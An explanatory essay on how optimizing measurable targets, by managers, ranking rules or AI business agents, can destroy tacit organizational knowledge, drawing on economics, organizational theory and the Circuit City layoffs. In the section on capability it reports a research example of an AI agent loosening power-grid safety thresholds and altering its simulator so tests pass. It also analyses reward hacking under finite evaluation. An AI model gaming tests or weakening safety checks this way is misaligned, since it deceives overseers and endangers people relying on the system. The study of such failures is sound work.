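# How optimizing for measurable results can destroy tacit organizational knowledge

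## Tacit knowledge in organizations and the objectives that leave it out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use in their work but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. Every organization depends on some of it. Managers also set numerical targets, compare what staff produce with what they cost, and have begun to hand such comparisons to software that acts on them. These measures rarely include know-how that nobody has written down. Someone who tries hard to improve the measures may therefore remove know-how that the organization needs and see only improvement.

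In an invented example, five people support a company's payments system. Four of them each cost the company $1,200 a week and close about 30 tickets, which are logged requests or faults. The fifth, the senior technician, costs $1,800 and closes about ten. She spends much of her week helping the other four, who bring her cases that puzzle them and close them after she asks two or three questions. She is also the only one who can restore the system after a failure that happens every year or two, when a batch of payments stops halfway and only some of the money has reached the bank. Restarting in the wrong order pays some people twice. The team's recovery document lists the commands, but she follows it loosely because the right next step depends on the state of the half-finished batch.

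In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson studied a telephone hotline that answered personnel questions at a Silicon Valley company over 18 months. In one call they filmed, an agent, Joan, found that the company's database listed the caller as having eye-care cover but the provider's records showed none. She paused for five seconds, then asked Nichole, a senior agent to whom the others brought obscure cases. Nichole told her in a few sentences whom to ring and what to pass on to the benefits department. Joan opened none of the many online documents within reach. A search might have returned dozens, and agents had to begin their answer within 45 to 60 seconds. Joan later indexed the call in a tracking system that produced statistics for management, but Ackerman and Halverson describe no entry for Nichole's part in it. This single call shows how such help works, but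 not how common it is.

### What makes knowledge tacit

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains this by arguing that a person performing a skill attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. A cyclist, for example, attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts. Polanyi calls attention to the whole "focal knowing" and reliance on the parts "subsidiary knowing". He argues that nobody can know the same thing in both ways at once, so a cyclist who fixed all attention on the muscular acts would lose the ability to ride.

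Diagnosis is similar. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but Polanyi holds that the list is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside. The pupil must discover, by intelligent effort, what the teacher could not tell. Observers who study a worker's movements can identify some of the acts that make up a skill. In Polanyi's view they can never identify all of it, because a learner who has mastered each act must still find the knack of combining them. The payments technician could dictate every command she has typed during a recovery without conveying how she reads the batch.

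Polanyi went on to argue that all understanding has a tacit part. That may be right, but it is too broad to help anyone identify the know-how a particular company could lose. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, based on what keeps it from being put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to know. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins gives the example of scientists who learned to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. Much of what they had to learn from one another was relational, yet they still needed contact with someone who had it. Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells a plainer case from Xerox, in which a veteran service engineer sent in a better way to install a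 machine. He heard nothing for six months, then saw his idea in a company bulletin under the name of the person who had taken his call, and he never submitted another.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a baker's skill in kneading dough. The management writers Nonaka and Takeuchi claimed that engineers had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge in a home bread-making machine. Ribeiro and Collins (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this claim by baking with and without the machine and comparing what the baker had to do. Collins later concluded that machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal, because the people who eat bread set that standard.

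That judgement is collective tacit knowledge. People acquire it by living or working among others, and Collins can't foresee anyone being able to spell it out. The Xerox technicians whom the anthropologist Julian Orr studied in the 1980s had it too. Orr found that they solved their hardest problems by telling each other "war stories" over meals. Some of the knowledge in the stories wasn't collective in Collins's sense. In one story, a dead component produced a misleading error code after an upgrade. Two technicians had lost four hours to it, and any colleague who heard the story could avoid the same loss. The technicians' collective knowledge lay more in how they handled customers. By Brand's account, they worried more about a substitute damaging relations with the customer's office than about what the substitute might do to the machines.

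Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together. Bodily skill hardly matters in a payments team. Much of what the senior technician knows is probably relational, and she would explain it if anyone thought to ask. Her sense of how long a client will tolerate a late payment before it becomes a crisis is closer to collective knowledge. Together, these two kinds of knowledge give the company a *tacit capability*, something it can do only because of its members' tacit knowledge. In this case, the company can recover from the half-finished batch. The technician is a *knowledge holder*, a person whose departure would remove or weaken such a capability.

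### Facts, hireable skill and goodwill

People use the phrase "tacit knowledge" loosely, and it often ends up covering things that behave quite differently.

The phone number of the bank's night desk may be an undocumented fact, but anyone who knows it can pass it on in one sentence, and the listener can use it at once. Xerox technicians eventually filled a database called Eureka with fairly similar material, such as a tip to load a certain coated paper curl down in one tray, contrary to their training. The border between undocumented facts and relational tacit knowledge is blurred, since people can make relational knowledge explicit a piece at a time. With relational knowledge, though, usually nobody yet knows which question to ask.

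A company can hire people with general skills. Half of Orr's technicians had studied technical subjects at junior college, a fifth had learned their trade in the armed forces, and Xerox trained all of them at its own centre. None of this taught them the oddities of a copier that engineers had modified after the course. Similarly, a company can hire someone with the payments technician's command of databases, but a new hire would not have her familiarity with this system and these four colleagues.

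Goodwill, the willingness to do more than the job demands, can disappear while the knowledge stays. The Xerox veteran who stopped sending in suggestions still knew how to install the machine. An organization can also lose knowledge without losing goodwill, as happens whenever a devoted employee retires.

### Where an organization keeps what it knows

Tacit knowledge is one part of *organizational memory*: what an organization retains from its past, in people, relationships, routines, tools and records. The usual starting point is a 1991 article by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. More than 300 articles had cited it when Anderson and Sun (2010), in *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, examined what later authors took from it. Walsh and Ungson describe memory as a set of stores, of which Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, list five:

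- individuals, with their own recollections;
- culture, the shared way of perceiving problems;
- transformations, the logic by which the organization turns inputs into outputs, in practice its routines and procedures;
- structure, the division of roles;
- ecology, the physical layout of the workplace.

Ackerman and Halverson also count archives, and they add the company's internal databases and paper files. They suppose Walsh and Ungson left these out by oversight. The stores are easy to find in the payments team. The technician remembers past failures. The team has a habit of walking over to ask, a fixed order of checks before each batch, a rule about who approves changes, desks within earshot, a file of old tickets, and the recovery document.

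The list is a classification rather than an empirical finding, and Fiedler and Welpe point out that the 1991 article cites no quantitative study. Ackerman and Halverson object to the idea that memory sits in stores. They counted nine states of memory in Joan's one call, including a scrap of paper, and each was useful only because Joan knew how to interpret it. A person who files a record strips away its context, and the next reader has to supply one. On this view, the recovery document is part of the company's memory only as long as someone can relate it to a real half-finished batch. Finding out how much each store keeps when people leave would require measurement.

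The psychologist Daniel Wegner's idea of *transactive memory* adds relationships, which the list of stores barely covers. Transactive memory is a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. Each member carries a rough directory of what the others know in detail, and so can draw on far more than one person could remember. According to Wegner's *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (1995), members must update their directories, allocate new information to the right person, and coordinate its retrieval to keep such a system going. Directories matter at work because people turn to each other for answers. *Technology Is Not Enough*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that people are about five times more likely to ask friends or colleagues than to use other sources.

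*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) gives some evidence that these directories exist without anyone drawing them up. The researchers recruited 59 dating couples, kept some together and re-paired the others with strangers. Each pair studied 64 sentences from seven fields, such as food, history and television, without talking. Each person then wrote down the key items alone. The researchers told some pairs who should remember which fields. The figures are the average number of items that at least one partner recalled.

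| | No assigned fields | Assigned fields |
|---|---|---|
| Real couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Pairs of strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

Real couples did better than strangers when no scheme was imposed, but worse when they had to follow one. Wegner and colleagues infer that the scheme interfered with a division of labour the couples already had. They concede that the couples' advantage without a scheme was not very robust, though the reversal was clearer. Dating couples, who had been close for just under 20 months on average, also differ considerably from a support team. Still, the experiment detected an arrangement that no participant had written down, and the payments team has one too. Four of its members know when to go to the technician, and she knows which of them has dealt with which client.

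### Optimizers and what they leave out

An *optimizer* is any person, rule or machine that chooses the action scoring highest on a stated objective. It acts on behalf of a *principal*, which can be a person or an organization. Principals care about many things and can rarely list them all, so they give the optimizer a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for everything they care about. An *omitted attribute* is something the principal values that the proxy objective leaves out.

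In the payments case the company is the principal. The optimizer could be an operations manager with a cost target, a rule that ranks staff by output, or a *business agent*, meaning an AI system that takes actions in a company's operations over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Suppose the proxy objective is a low cost per ticket:

cost per ticket = weekly pay ÷ tickets closed = $6,600 ÷ 130 ≈ $51

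This formula doesn't include the ability to recover from the batch failure. If the whole team forgot overnight how to do it, the figure would still be $51 the next morning. Recovery is therefore an omitted attribute, and theorists have proved results about how maximizing an incomplete objective affects the attributes it omits.

Being left out of the objective is different from being tacit. The formula could omit clients' trust in the company, which isn't anyone's know-how. It could also include a tacit capability if the company rehearsed the recovery twice a year and recorded how long it took, and nobody would have to explain how the technician does it.

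As things stand, her work leaves these traces:

| What the technician does or can do | Record it leaves | What reaches the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Closes ten tickets a week | Ten tickets in her name | 10 tickets |
| Works a full week | Timesheet | 40 hours |
| Draws the highest pay in the team | Payroll entry | $1,800, or $180 per ticket against $40 for each colleague |
| Helps a colleague through a puzzling case | One ticket in the colleague's name | One more ticket for the colleague |
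| Talks a colleague out of a risky change | None, since no fault occurs | Nothing |
| Knows whom to call at the bank, and when | None | Nothing |
| Can recover a half-finished batch | A report on the last failure, over a year old | Nothing this quarter |

When she helps a colleague with a puzzling case, the dashboard counts the result as the colleague's output. No one has falsified the record, since the colleague did close the ticket and the ticket system has only one field for the person who closed it.

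Xerox had the same difficulty with its technicians' conversations. Many managers at headquarters took Orr's research as proof that the technicians were wasting paid time on chat, Brand writes, and some proposed to save money by cutting it back. When one district in Colorado gave its technicians two-way radios, they reported after six months that the radios helped with diagnosis, morale and the training of newcomers. But the corporation wanted demonstrable dollar savings, and evidence of those came only from Eureka, the database of tips. Its designers gave an early version to 40 technicians in France and matched them with 40 who did not have it. After two months, the first group's parts costs and average service times were each about 10% lower. The designers were testing their own system, so the size of the effect calls for some caution, but they used standard measures that Xerox had been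 collecting all along. Until someone compared two groups, Xerox could not use those figures to separate the effect of what technicians learned from one another from everything else that affected a repair.

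## Why maximizing an incomplete objective drains what it omits

Suppose the payments company starts paying a bonus for each ticket closed. The senior technician can now earn more by closing tickets than by answering her colleagues' questions, even if the answers are worth more to the company. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of this problem. In one of its examples, critics of bonuses for good test results feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They preferred a fixed salary, and Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when the critics would be right.

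### How a bonus draws effort away from other work

In a two-task version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a task that the employer can measure and t₂ into one that the employer cannot. The employer observes x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and pays αx + β. Here β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. The employer gains B(t₁, t₂) from the work, and the worker bears a personal cost c(t₁, t₂). The worker picks the efforts that bring the most pay net of this cost, and the employer sets the bonus with that response in mind. As long as the worker does some of each task, the best bonus rate is

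α = (B₁ − B₂ × c₁₂/c₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. The subscripts on c mark second derivatives of the cost, and the ratio c₁₂/c₂₂ is the effort the worker withdraws from the unmeasured task for each extra unit put into the measured one. The numerator is the employer's net gain from extra effort on the measured task. The denominator lowers the bonus further when the measurement is noisy (σ² is the variance of the error) and the worker dislikes risk (r measures how much).

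If an hour of the technician's help is worth twice an hour of her ticket work, and she gives up half an hour of help for each extra hour on tickets, the net gain is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The company should then pay no bonus, however accurately it counts tickets. But when doing one task makes the other easier, c₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for the measured task encourages the unmeasured one too. Ticket work might have this effect if it kept the technician up to date with the system.

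The result is starker when the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and that the job is worthless if nobody does the unmeasured task. Any positive bonus then moves all of the worker's effort to the measured task, because an hour there is no harder and pays more. Under a fixed wage the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will follow the employer's wishes, so the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and a date is easy to check. The homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are much harder to write into a contract. A technician who likes her colleagues would probably not stop helping them at the first dollar of bonus,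 but she will still shift some effort away from helping if the two tasks compete for her time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply similar reasoning to an asset whose changes in value nobody can measure, such as customers' goodwill. An employee can spend effort on producing output to sell now or on looking after the asset. If the employer owns the asset and both tasks are important, the best employment contract is again a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast food, where firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. This pattern fits the model, but other explanations could fit it too.

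A tacit capability resembles such an asset. It needs upkeep, including the hours the technician spends on other people's cases, and no account records its value. Unlike a restaurant, it can partly leave with the employee.

### When the optimizer moves the resources itself

Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer knows that the unmeasured task matters and sets the bonus accordingly. An optimizer whose only objective is cost per ticket makes no such allowance. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this kind of optimizer. The state of the world, s, consists of L numbers, one for each attribute the principal values. The principal's true utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so the optimizer can reach only states with C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound. The optimizer is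 given a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of those J. It moves through feasible states towards the highest proxy score it can get.

In an invented example, let m be the payments company's measured output and k its tacit capability. The company values m + 2k, but the optimizer maximizes only m. Resources limit the two to m² + k² ≤ 100, and neither can be negative. The company starts at m = 5 and k = 5, which uses only half of its resources.

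| | Measured output m (the proxy) | Tacit capability k | Resources used | True value m + 2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| No slack left | 8.66 | 5 | 100 | 18.66 |
| Value back to its starting level | 9.63 | 2.68 | 100 | 15 |
| Highest proxy score | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Best state for the company | 4.47 | 8.94 | 100 | 22.36 |

Between the first two rows, the optimizer turns idle resources into output, perhaps by ending duplicate data entry, and value rises from 15 to 18.66, as the company would want. After that, it can raise m only by taking resources from k. At first, m rises at a rate of 0.58 units per unit of k given up, although a unit of k is worth two of m. The rate worsens as k shrinks. By the time m reaches 9.63, the company has lost everything it gained from removing slack, and at (10, 0) its value is a third below where it started. Measured output rises at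 every step, so a manager who watches only m won't see the loss.

The table also shows a favorable case, in which the optimizer uses up the slack before cutting k. Since k does not count towards the proxy, the optimizer could instead cut k from the beginning and go from (5, 5) to (10, 0).

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in an example about ranking online content. The example has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of their values must again sum to at most 100. Optimizing a proxy made of any two attributes eventually left total utility lower than at the start.

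### What the two theorems establish

They prove in Theorem 1 that if the optimizer settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If the optimizer had stopped with some k left, it could give up a little k and, because cost rises with every attribute, use the freed resources to get a little more m. That would raise the proxy score, so the optimizer would not yet have reached the highest score. The theorem holds for any number of attributes, provided that the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it contains.

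Driving an omitted quantity to its lower bound is not always bad. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a case where x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the optimizer gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so minimizing x is also best for the principal. A company that lets its knowledge of a discontinued product fade may be in this position.

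Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to any chosen level u or below, however low u is, as long as any one of the omitted attributes has a low enough lower bound. The condition is that, ignoring lower bounds, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u to the principal is compact for every u. Compact here means closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the constraint or is worth less than u. Broadly, this holds when extra amounts of an attribute matter less and less, or require more and more resources, compared with the others. The condition is also necessary, since without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that avoids this outcome.

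The proof extends the swap in Theorem 1. The feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute in that state is above its lower bound, the optimizer can lower it slightly and raise a measured one. The new state scores higher than every feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. Any optimizer that keeps approaching the maximum score will eventually exceed the highest score among states worth at least u, and its state will then be worth less than u.

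The damage depends on how low the omitted attribute can go, as another of Neth's examples shows. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither attribute below 0. The optimizer ends near (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. If y could fall to −10, the optimizer would lower it that far to raise x by less than 0.1, and true utility would drop to about −5.7.

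Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower bound, although an incomplete proxy can do harm even when losses are limited. A company's losses usually are. It can lose an entire capability and go bankrupt, but its owners generally lose no more than they invested. The arbitrarily large losses of Theorem 2 therefore describe a staffing decision poorly. Theorem 1 fits better, and the damage then depends on how much of the capability there was to lose. If the payments company had started at (5, 2), with a value of 9, the move to (10, 0) would have been an improvement. In the same paper, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that certain remedies work, such as revising the proxy as conditions change.

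### Giving the omitted attribute some weight

Few optimizers ignore everything outside their targets. A manager with a cost target may still care about the company, and developers train AI agents to respect more than a single score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis to such agents. In the model, a share λ of an agent's behaviour follows the evaluation and the rest follows the principal's true values. If an attribute has true weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w, so an attribute the evaluation omits gets only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that an agent with limited effort then puts less into the omitted attributes than the principal would want, if it puts anything into them at all.

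The payments example fits their assumptions if m and k are the square roots of the effort spent on each, and total effort is 100 units. With a weight of 1 on m, the agent maximizes m + 2(1 − λ)k, with the following results.

| Share λ that follows the evaluation | Weight on k | m | k | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 9.81 | 1.96 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 21.2 |
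| 0 | 2 | 4.47 | 8.94 | 22.4 |

With half of the correct weight, the company still gets about 95% of the best possible value. With a tenth, it ends up below its starting value of 15, and it breaks even at about a seventh. These figures depend on the smooth curve in the example. With a straight-line limit such as x + y ≤ 5, a small change in the weights can move the optimizer from one extreme to the other.

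*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that including every attribute the principal values is not enough if the proxy trades them off at the wrong rates. Maximizing a proxy that rises with every valued attribute leads to an efficient state, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But for any efficient state, even the one the principal likes least, some proxy of this kind has its highest score there. For example, an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant may sacrifice customer satisfaction completely to serve more meals, even though it values both and has accurate data on both. The paper shows only that such proxies exist and does not estimate how often training would produce one. For the payments company, a new "knowledge" score on the dashboard would help only if it carried enough weight against cost.

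### Why greater capability can make the result worse

In the payments example, a manager who can find only obvious waste might stop near (8.66, 5), leaving the company better off. A more thorough optimizer with the same objective continues to (10, 0). Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this pattern holds generally for objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent achieved them.

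Marklund and colleagues begin with a designer who fixes a proxy objective in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy score. They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two benchmarks. The higher benchmark is the best an agent could do on average if it chose its plan knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. Such an agent achieves little, but it also lacks the competence to do much harm. The lower benchmark is the result when an agent with full knowledge of the environment maximizes an objective unrelated to what the designer wants.

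Their main theorem is that, to avoid this, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the designer's preferences. They assume that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and p is the highest average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome. In a complicated environment p is tiny, because the designer cannot know in advance which outcomes will be possible. In effect, the designer has to supply a long list of acceptable alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

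Capability matters because only a competent agent can reach the strange outcomes that score well on the proxy. In an example from the paper, an agent maintains the software of a power grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would hardly get a software change accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove a converse, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, even a proxy that carries little information can do better than the higher benchmark if something limits how hard the agent optimizes it.

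An ordinary staffing decision differs greatly from the situation in the theorem. A manager deciding which of five people to keep has 32 possible teams to compare, and similar teams usually perform similarly. The manager can therefore learn something from one cut about the next, whereas in the theorem the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes, but the clusters are still independent of each other. A company can also change its objective after a bad quarter and try to hire someone back, and no manager knows a firm as completely as the theorem's agent knows its environment. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that dismissing a technician will be a catastrophe, but it does give a reason to expect that a stronger optimizer will do more damage with the same flawed target.

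The distance shrinks when a business agent can do more than recommend whom to dismiss. According to Wang and Huang, an agent's tools interact, so the number of things that can go wrong grows with the number of pairs of tools. Five tools make 10 pairs and 20 tools make 190. If a fixed share of the pairs matters and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of relevant attributes that the evaluation covers falls towards zero as tools are added. An agent has many more ways to trade k for m if it can also reassign work, rewrite procedures and close support channels.

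### Would a profit maximizer keep the technician?

Know-how is useful to a company mainly because it raises profit. A profit maximizer should therefore keep everyone who brings in more than they cost, even if its objective omits tacit knowledge. This is a serious objection to using Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model here. In their model, raising any attribute uses resources, so an omitted attribute only competes with the proxy for resources and never helps to raise it. Tacit capability often does help. If each unit of k also brought in one unit of profit, an optimizer that accounted for this would maximize m + k and finish at (7.07, 7.07), with a value of 21.2. Wang and Huang similarly concede that effort on measured attributes can also improve unmeasured ones, which reduces the neglect but does not remove it unless the two move together perfectly.

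Some invented figures show how strong the objection is. Suppose the payments batch fails once every two years on average, and each failure costs the company $400,000 if the technician is not there. Dismissing her saves $1,800 a week, but her colleagues would have to close her ten weekly tickets at $40 each, so the net saving is $1,400 a week, or $18,200 a quarter. The expected loss from failures is an eighth of $400,000, or $50,000 a quarter. A profit maximizer with these figures would keep her. If it dismisses her, something else must have gone wrong, and there are three main possibilities.

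An objective can leave out something the company values. This may be something other than profit, such as sparing a client's employees the trouble caused by a late payment. More often, the company wants profit but gives the optimizer a target that is only a means to profit, such as a low cost per ticket. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight substitution of this kind can do severe damage. In the paper's example, an agent starts in an ordinary state with no reward and passes through a stepping stone, where the reward is −1, to reach a goal with a large reward M. It then returns to the ordinary state and usually stays there for a long time. Suppose the designer gives the stepping stone a reward of M/20 because it leads to the goal. If M is large and the wait is long, the agent scores best by staying on the stepping stone forever.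 Under the designer's true reward, it then loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

Closed tickets can work like the stepping stone. A support team can close tickets for the same recurring fault every week with very little effort on each, while removing the cause takes months and leaves fewer easy tickets to close. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems cover objectives that omit something valuable, provided it competes with the target for resources. Marklund and colleagues' 2026 theorem also concerns flawed objectives, but it makes much stronger assumptions.

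A second possibility is that the objective is right but the optimizer's model of the company is wrong. Nothing in this quarter's data connects the technician with recovering a failed batch, so an optimizer that relies on those data puts the expected loss from her departure at zero, counts a saving of $18,200 and dismisses her. Profit will then fall, so the optimizer has failed by its own standard. None of the theorems covers this mistake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimizer reaches the highest proxy score, and the agent in the 2026 theorem knows how its environment works. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer cannot measure the second task but knows that it matters. Greater capability would also have the opposite effect here. A better-informed optimizer that maximizes profit is more likely to keep the technician, while one that minimizes cost per ticket has no more reason to keep her than before.

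The third possibility is that the damage comes after the period that the objective covers. A short horizon matters when the cost arrives late. If failures are equally likely every week and their whole cost falls at once, the expected loss exceeds the saving in the same proportion over a quarter as over ten years. But suppose only $40,000 of the $400,000 is immediate, and the rest is income from clients who leave when their contracts end the following year. The expected loss within the quarter is then $5,000, well below the saving of $18,200, so maximizing quarterly profit means dismissing her, even with complete information. Next year's profit is in effect an omitted attribute, so Theorem 1 applies wherever the company can exchange it for profit now. Holmstrom and Milgrom's unmeasured asset is similar, since neglecting it also does little harm in the current period.

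These cases look much the same from outside, because in each the company dismisses the technician, the quarterly figures improve, and a later recovery fails. They differ in whether information would have changed the decision. An optimizer that was wrong about the company would have kept her if told beforehand that only she could recover a failed batch, and what a failure would cost, but one that minimizes cost per ticket, or counts only this quarter's profit, would have dismissed her anyway.

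## How selection rules single out knowledge holders

A manager who has to shrink a team of five could compare every possible smaller team, but that takes time and a good understanding of how the members depend on each other. It is easier to rank the staff by a figure the company already has for each person and dismiss people from the bottom up until the cut is large enough. The choice of figure then largely decides who goes, and several common choices put people like the senior payments technician near the bottom.

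### Own output and marginal contribution

Suppose, to use round numbers, that each of the technician's four colleagues closes 100 tickets a month and she closes 60, so the team closes 460. Of each colleague's 100 tickets, 20 depend on her help. The company has to dismiss one person.

A ranking by tickets closed puts the technician last, with 60. If the company dismisses her, each of her four colleagues also loses the 20 tickets that needed her help, so the team closes 320, not the 400 forecast by subtracting only her own tickets from the total. If the company dismisses a colleague instead, the remaining three close 100 each and the technician still closes 60, for a total of 360. The costs below use the same weekly pay as before.

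| Who leaves | Forecast tickets | Actual tickets | Monthly pay | Forecast cost per ticket | Actual cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 460 | 460 | $28,600 | $62 | $62 |
| The technician | 400 | 320 | $20,800 | $52 | $65 |
| A colleague | 360 | 360 | $23,400 | $65 | $65 |

The forecast goes wrong because it confuses a person's *own output* with their *marginal contribution*. Own output is the number of tickets closed in that person's name, while marginal contribution is the amount by which the team's output would fall if they left. For each colleague both are 100, but for the technician they are 60 and 140. The five marginal contributions add up to 540, more than the team's 460 tickets, because each of the 80 assisted tickets needs two people and counts in full for both. Splitting those tickets equally would give the technician 100 and each colleague 90. These shares add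 up to 460, but they don't predict what happens when someone leaves.

The technician's lead is not very secure. If her colleagues could solve half of the 80 tickets without her, her marginal contribution would drop to 100, the same as theirs. Because she earns more, the two cuts would then leave the company with exactly the same cost per ticket, so tickets and pay alone give little reason to prefer either. The ranking is misleading because it makes her dismissal look like a clear improvement, from $62 to $52, although either cut would make the figure worse. None of these numbers includes her ability to recover a half-finished batch, which is the best reason to keep her.

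The company can't tell from its list of closed tickets that 140 of them depended on her help. It could add a field to each ticket for whoever helped, but that wouldn't show whether the colleague would have managed alone. Records of who consults whom have the same weakness. The company can learn more from her holidays. If she is away for two weeks, each colleague should close about 37 tickets instead of 46, and the company can compare this with the weeks when another colleague was away. It would have to allow for quiet seasons and for puzzling cases that people put aside until she returns. Even then, a batch probably wouldn't fail during the two weeks she was away, so the comparison would miss her help with such failures.

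### Pay above the market rate

Some companies compare each employee's pay with what other employers pay for the same job. The comparison treats everyone with the same job title as doing the same work, so an employee whose knowledge justifies higher pay appears overpaid.

Circuit City, then the second-largest consumer electronics retailer in the United States, applied such a rule in March 2007. Circuit City (2007) announced that about 3,400 store employees were leaving that day. It had focused on those earning "well above the market-based salary range for their role" and would hire replacements at the market rate. A company spokesman told The Militant (2007) that the choice "had nothing to do with their skills". The company did have some data on skill, since managers could use the sales system to track each employee's performance in almost real time, according to its annual report (Circuit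 City, *Form 10-K*, 2008).

Where raises follow good reviews, a rule that selects people for layoff by their pay tends to pick out those their managers valued. The Christian Science Monitor's *When a layoff is the reward for experience* describes one such worker, Dan Weidler, who had sold electronics at a California store for 11 years. He had received regular raises, and his reviews called him a "superstar". His case alone doesn't show that the laid-off workers as a group were better than average, but an analyst quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Circuit City plans to replace 3400 with low cost hires* (2007) thought they were "arguably the most successful salespeople in the company".

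Circuit City had warned of volatile sales in the first half of its financial year and planned to recover before the holiday season. Instead it lost $207.3 million in the quarter that ended in November, compared with $20.4 million a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Loss zaps stock of Circuit City* (2007). Its larger rival, Best Buy, had just reported a 52% rise in quarterly profit. Philip Schoonover, Circuit City's chief executive, told analysts that the company had underestimated how its cost savings would affect sales. By then a regional vice-president had sent former employees a letter inviting them back, which Consumerist's *Fired By Circuit City?* (2007) reproduced.

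Over the full year, the company's wider cost-cutting programme saved about $200 million against planned spending, $50 million more than the target. Yet the company lost $319.9 million, and because sales fell, its overheads rose from about 22.9% to 23.6% of sales. It had only 37 fewer US employees at the end of the year than at the start, so any damage from the March dismissals came from who left, not from a smaller workforce.

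How much damage they did is unclear. In its annual report, the company blamed several store changes that it had made "too quickly", including the new pay bands, a new staffing model and simplified procedures. It believed these changes had reduced the share of shoppers who bought something, as well as sales of accessories, services and warranties. These declines fit a loss of experienced salespeople, but they also fit Schoonover's explanation, reported by TWICE, that staff were still learning seven new procedures when the peak season began.

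There were other causes too. About $127 million of the year's loss was an accounting charge against tax assets. An analyst quoted in Ryan's *Circuit City Blows Another Fuse* (2007) mainly blamed the poor layout of the 400 oldest stores, many of them in unattractive places. Comparing stores that lost many experienced staff with stores that lost few would help separate these causes, but Circuit City reported its US results for all stores together. By the time it filed for bankruptcy in November 2008, its suppliers had also tightened their credit, according to *Circuit City files for bankruptcy* (Associated Press, 2008).

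The Circuit City case is better evidence about the pay rule than about tacit capability. Much of what the salespeople knew was probably general skill that the company could have hired again at a higher wage. The company did not mention AI when it announced the cuts, and it would have needed only a payroll list and a table of market salaries to choose whom to lay off.

### Activity logs

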